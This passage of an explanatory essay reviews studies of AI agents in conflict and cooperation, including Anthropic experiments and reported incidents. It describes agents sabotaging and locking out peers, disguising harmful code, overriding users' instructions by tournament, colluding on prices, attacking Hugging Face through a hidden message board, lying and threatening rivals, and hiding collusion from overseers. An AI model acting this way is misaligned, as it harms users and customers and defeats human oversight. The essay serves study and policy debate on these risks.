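All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked each other out, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised harmful code. One copy of the model Mythos Preview recognised that removing the others' access might hurt real colleagues, but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

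Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- *Force.* One agent locks the others out.
- *Passivity.* All but one of the agents refuse to take part any further.
- *Truce.* All the agents agree on a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- *Not settled.* The agents reach none of these outcomes.

About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

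The truce rate makes the Mythos models look more peaceful than they were, because Anthropic counted runs as truces even when one agent had won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and may take forceful action sooner. It suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents wanted.

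Anthropic reported these results about its own models. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that the company published them as a blog post without a formal paper or code. The researchers chose the contradictory tasks and granted the administrator rights, so the figures show how such fights end but not how often they would start. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but gives no details of the case.

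Using copies of one model probably made agreement easier too, because each copy was likely to find the others' proposals reasonable. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether Claude could reach a truce with another developer's system.

### Apologies and tournaments

In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left messages in the shared project apologising, explaining the conflict and asking a human to intervene. They also removed their harmful code. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity while it had behaved badly.

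Removing the code was probably more persuasive than the apology. An agent that intends to keep fighting can apologise without losing anything, but removing the code it fights with weakens it, and the other agents can check the shared machine to see whether the code is gone.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict with a tournament instead. They compared how well the application performed in each language, and the losers handed the project over to the winner. This resembles the simulated war that Clifton described.

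Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device. Each agent accepted a measurable criterion in advance, so the others could clearly judge whether it kept its word. But Anthropic mentions no penalty for ignoring the result, so Powell's objection applies here too, and the losing agents could apparently have kept fighting. They conceded because of how the model tends to behave, so agents with different training might have resumed fighting.

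The choice of criterion also favoured one side. In Anthropic's example, the agent working in Rust proposed that everyone agree on an objective test. In its reasoning, the agent noted that Rust would probably win, called the proposal self-serving but principled, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

Suppose each of three agents values getting its own language adopted at 1, losing at 0, and continuing to fight at 0.2 on average. If they draw lots, each expects one third, so all of them prefer this to fighting. If they instead use a performance test that gives Rust a 70 per cent chance of winning, Go 25 per cent and TypeScript 5 per cent, the Go agent still does slightly better than by fighting, but the TypeScript agent expects only 0.05. The TypeScript agent should therefore reject the test and ask for a lottery or a different criterion, such as how easily the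 user's staff could maintain the code.

The agents faced the same problem as negotiators who insist on different bargaining solutions. Several criteria would have been reasonable, and the choice among them largely determined who won, so even a test that everybody can verify may be unfair.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the tournament discarded the instructions of two of the three users. It did, but if the service could have only one backend, any outcome would have disappointed two users. The more serious fault is that the agents used a criterion none of the users had approved to decide who would lose. A user might have asked for TypeScript because nobody on the team could read Rust.

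Agents that stood down and asked for help left this decision to people. Anthropic's figure of 98 per cent includes both kinds of truce, and Anthropic does not report how many ended in tournaments. In the terms that Dafoe and colleagues introduced, the tournaments solved a "horizontal" problem between the parties but made a "vertical" one worse, because two agents stopped doing what their users had asked.

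### What was missing at the start

The agents in the CoopEval and CT-Bench experiments could use contracts that software enforced. Anthropic's agents had to improvise truces, which resemble weaker versions of familiar mechanisms. Asking a human to intervene is like delegating to a mediator, except that nobody had appointed one, and the tournament is like a contract with no penalty for breaking it.

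Repeated contact may have helped, because an agent that kept fighting could expect more retaliation. But repeated contact alone cannot explain the truces, since the older models also had four hours together and often failed to settle. Retaliation encourages cooperation only if the target understands what provoked it. An agent that thinks it is facing a saboteur will probably take retaliation as further sabotage.

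Telling the agents about each other's instructions would have removed this misunderstanding. Letting them talk might also have helped, although some of Anthropic's other experiments suggest that communication is often not enough. In one, groups of four agents with no conflict of interest chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

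Similarity did not guarantee cooperation either. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, copies of the same agent all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

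The agents also had no one in charge. Anthropic tested one form of leadership when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. In some groups, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and all the games were bad. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* suggests that the agent was chief executive in name only, because it could not cancel work, control a budget or refer unclear instructions to a human.

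In the same task, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code with other agents and still got most of its work accepted into the project. Avoiding clashes is harder when agents want different versions of the same backend.

The commentary recommends setting some rules that the agents cannot change. These would cap each agent's use of resources, restrict its permissions, force it to stop and call a human when instructions conflict, and leave the final check on the work to someone outside the group. Without administrator rights, the three agents would have had little to gain from attacking first. If they had stopped when they found the conflicting instructions, the tournament would have been unnecessary.

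These remedies are better suited to conflicts within one organisation, where someone has the authority to choose a language, than to disputes between rivals with no shared authority.

### Sellers that agree and customers who pay

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the agents represented only the sellers, whereas the users in the backend experiment had agents working for them. Between three and eight agents sold the same goods, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one agent pointed out that a price war would only hurt everyone's margins, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

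Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. The sellers set prices, and if their goods are identical, customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers pay 10 per unit, and 90 customers each buy one unit per round, dividing equally between sellers tied for the lowest price. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 units and makes 180 in profit. A seller that charges 15.99 instead takes all 90 customers and makes about 539. In a single round, each seller therefore has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to 10.

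Repetition changes this, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that after any undercutting all the sellers charge 10 forever. Keeping to 16 is then worth 180/(1 − δ) to each seller, while undercutting once is worth 539, so the agreement holds if δ is at least about 2/3. With *n* sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, so eight sellers need δ to be at least 7/8. In the example with three sellers, the agreement raises their combined profit by 540 per round, all of which comes from their customers.

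When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The board let each seller see at once if another undercut it, information it needs to retaliate. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because fully competitive sellers would also charge the same price, close to wholesale. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but does not report how far above the wholesale price the agents settled.

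*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares agents' prices with the equilibrium of a single round. When goods are identical and the cheapest seller takes the whole market, ordinary learning algorithms usually end up near that equilibrium, but language models can keep prices above it. Their recorded reasoning suggests that they often recognise that high prices are profitable, but whether those prices last depends on how sellers deploy the models and which competitors they face. Regulators therefore cannot assume that markets will stay competitive when language models replace older pricing software.

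Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested ways to bring prices back down, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and two prompts from an earlier study. One prompt produced significantly higher prices and profits than the other. Warning the agents in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive benchmark. Subtracting expected damages from colluding sellers' profits brought prices under the higher-price prompt close to that benchmark and left no significant gap between the prompts. Adding a seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the benchmark for a market with such a seller.

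Expected damages can make collusion unprofitable, much like a contract that outsiders impose on the sellers. If a seller makes 180 per round by colluding but has a one in four chance of having to pay 800, it loses 20 on average and does better to compete. This deterrent depends on a regulator detecting collusion often enough, which is harder if agents can match prices without exchanging a message. Garra calls the evidence preliminary.

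### Agents that bargain on behalf of users

Agents can also cost their own users money by bargaining badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings for employees at the company's San Francisco office. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

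According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Anthropic ran four versions of this market, but people exchanged goods based on the results of only one. In two versions, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This design can separate the effect of the model from differences between the people and their goods.

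Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. As sellers, they earned $2.68 more per item, and as buyers, they paid $2.45 less. The average deal was worth about $21.50, so each price difference was roughly an eighth of a typical price. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

Participants were broadly satisfied, and some said they would pay for such a service. Both sides of a sale can gain even if one has the weaker agent. If a seller values an old bicycle at $10 and a buyer values it at $40, any price in between benefits both, but the stronger agent can push the price to its own user's advantage. People who cannot tell that this is happening have little reason to complain or switch to a better agent.

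Project Deal is closer to real life than a payoff table, since people received the goods their agents agreed to buy. But the participants were colleagues trading cheap items, and Anthropic made both models. Larger gaps between agents could matter much more in negotiations over wages or houses, where users have more to lose and the other side has more reason to bargain hard.

### Whether better cooperation could harm people

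An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it and still leave other people worse off. Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that two players can often gain by joining forces against a third. Agents that get better at making and keeping deals may therefore also get better at exploiting whoever is left out. Repeated interaction can support a cartel just as well as an honest partnership, and transparency can help an AI system collude with its overseer.

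Groups of agents may also acquire abilities or aims that no single member has. Hammond and colleagues warned of this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), and Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that such dangers have since become real. In one case, a hacking group divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents, so each agent could do its part without seeing the campaign's purpose.

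In another case, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests set up a hidden message board, shared methods and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents justified continuing the attack by saying that their peers were doing it. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the research organisation METR documented cases in which agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group.

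OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an AI agent that assigns tasks to others, was an important reason they deferred to each other. If so, the deference that makes agents useful in a team also made it easier for a group to draw them away from their instructions. Anderson cautions that many details remain unclear. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker safeguards against hacking, so the incident is poor evidence of how agents would behave under normal controls.

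One reply to this argument is that AI systems that cannot cooperate also harm outsiders. Customers of an online service suffer if agents keep destroying each other's work, and civilians suffer in a war between states that fail to reach a deal. Cooperation can also benefit the public directly. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and share what they learned on a forum. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked alone. But the group used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. When the researchers counted only flaws in code that both had searched, the two methods did about equally well for the computation they used. A stronger argument for cooperation in this task is that the two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

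Making agents more competitive would not reliably prevent collusion either, because an agent that cares only about its own profits has good reason to join a profitable cartel. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and do well in business tasks, it lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

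A more promising response is to target harmful agreements and leave useful ones alone. Garra's two measures, damages and an additional seller, make price-fixing less profitable without stopping the agents from trading. Developers can similarly limit what a system and its overseer know about each other. Anderson recommends using a different model as the overseer, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model are likely to go wrong at the same time.

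Both measures require somebody to recognise the harmful agreement. Anderson doubts that developers can solve this by adding another language model to penalise bad behaviour. If collusion still earns a high reward, training may teach the agents to hide it, perhaps in messages that seem innocent to the overseer. Harm to customers can be easier to detect than a secret agreement, because a regulator can compare prices with costs without interpreting the agents' messages. There is no comparable test for harm to many other outsiders, such as a user whose instructions three agents quietly agree to drop.
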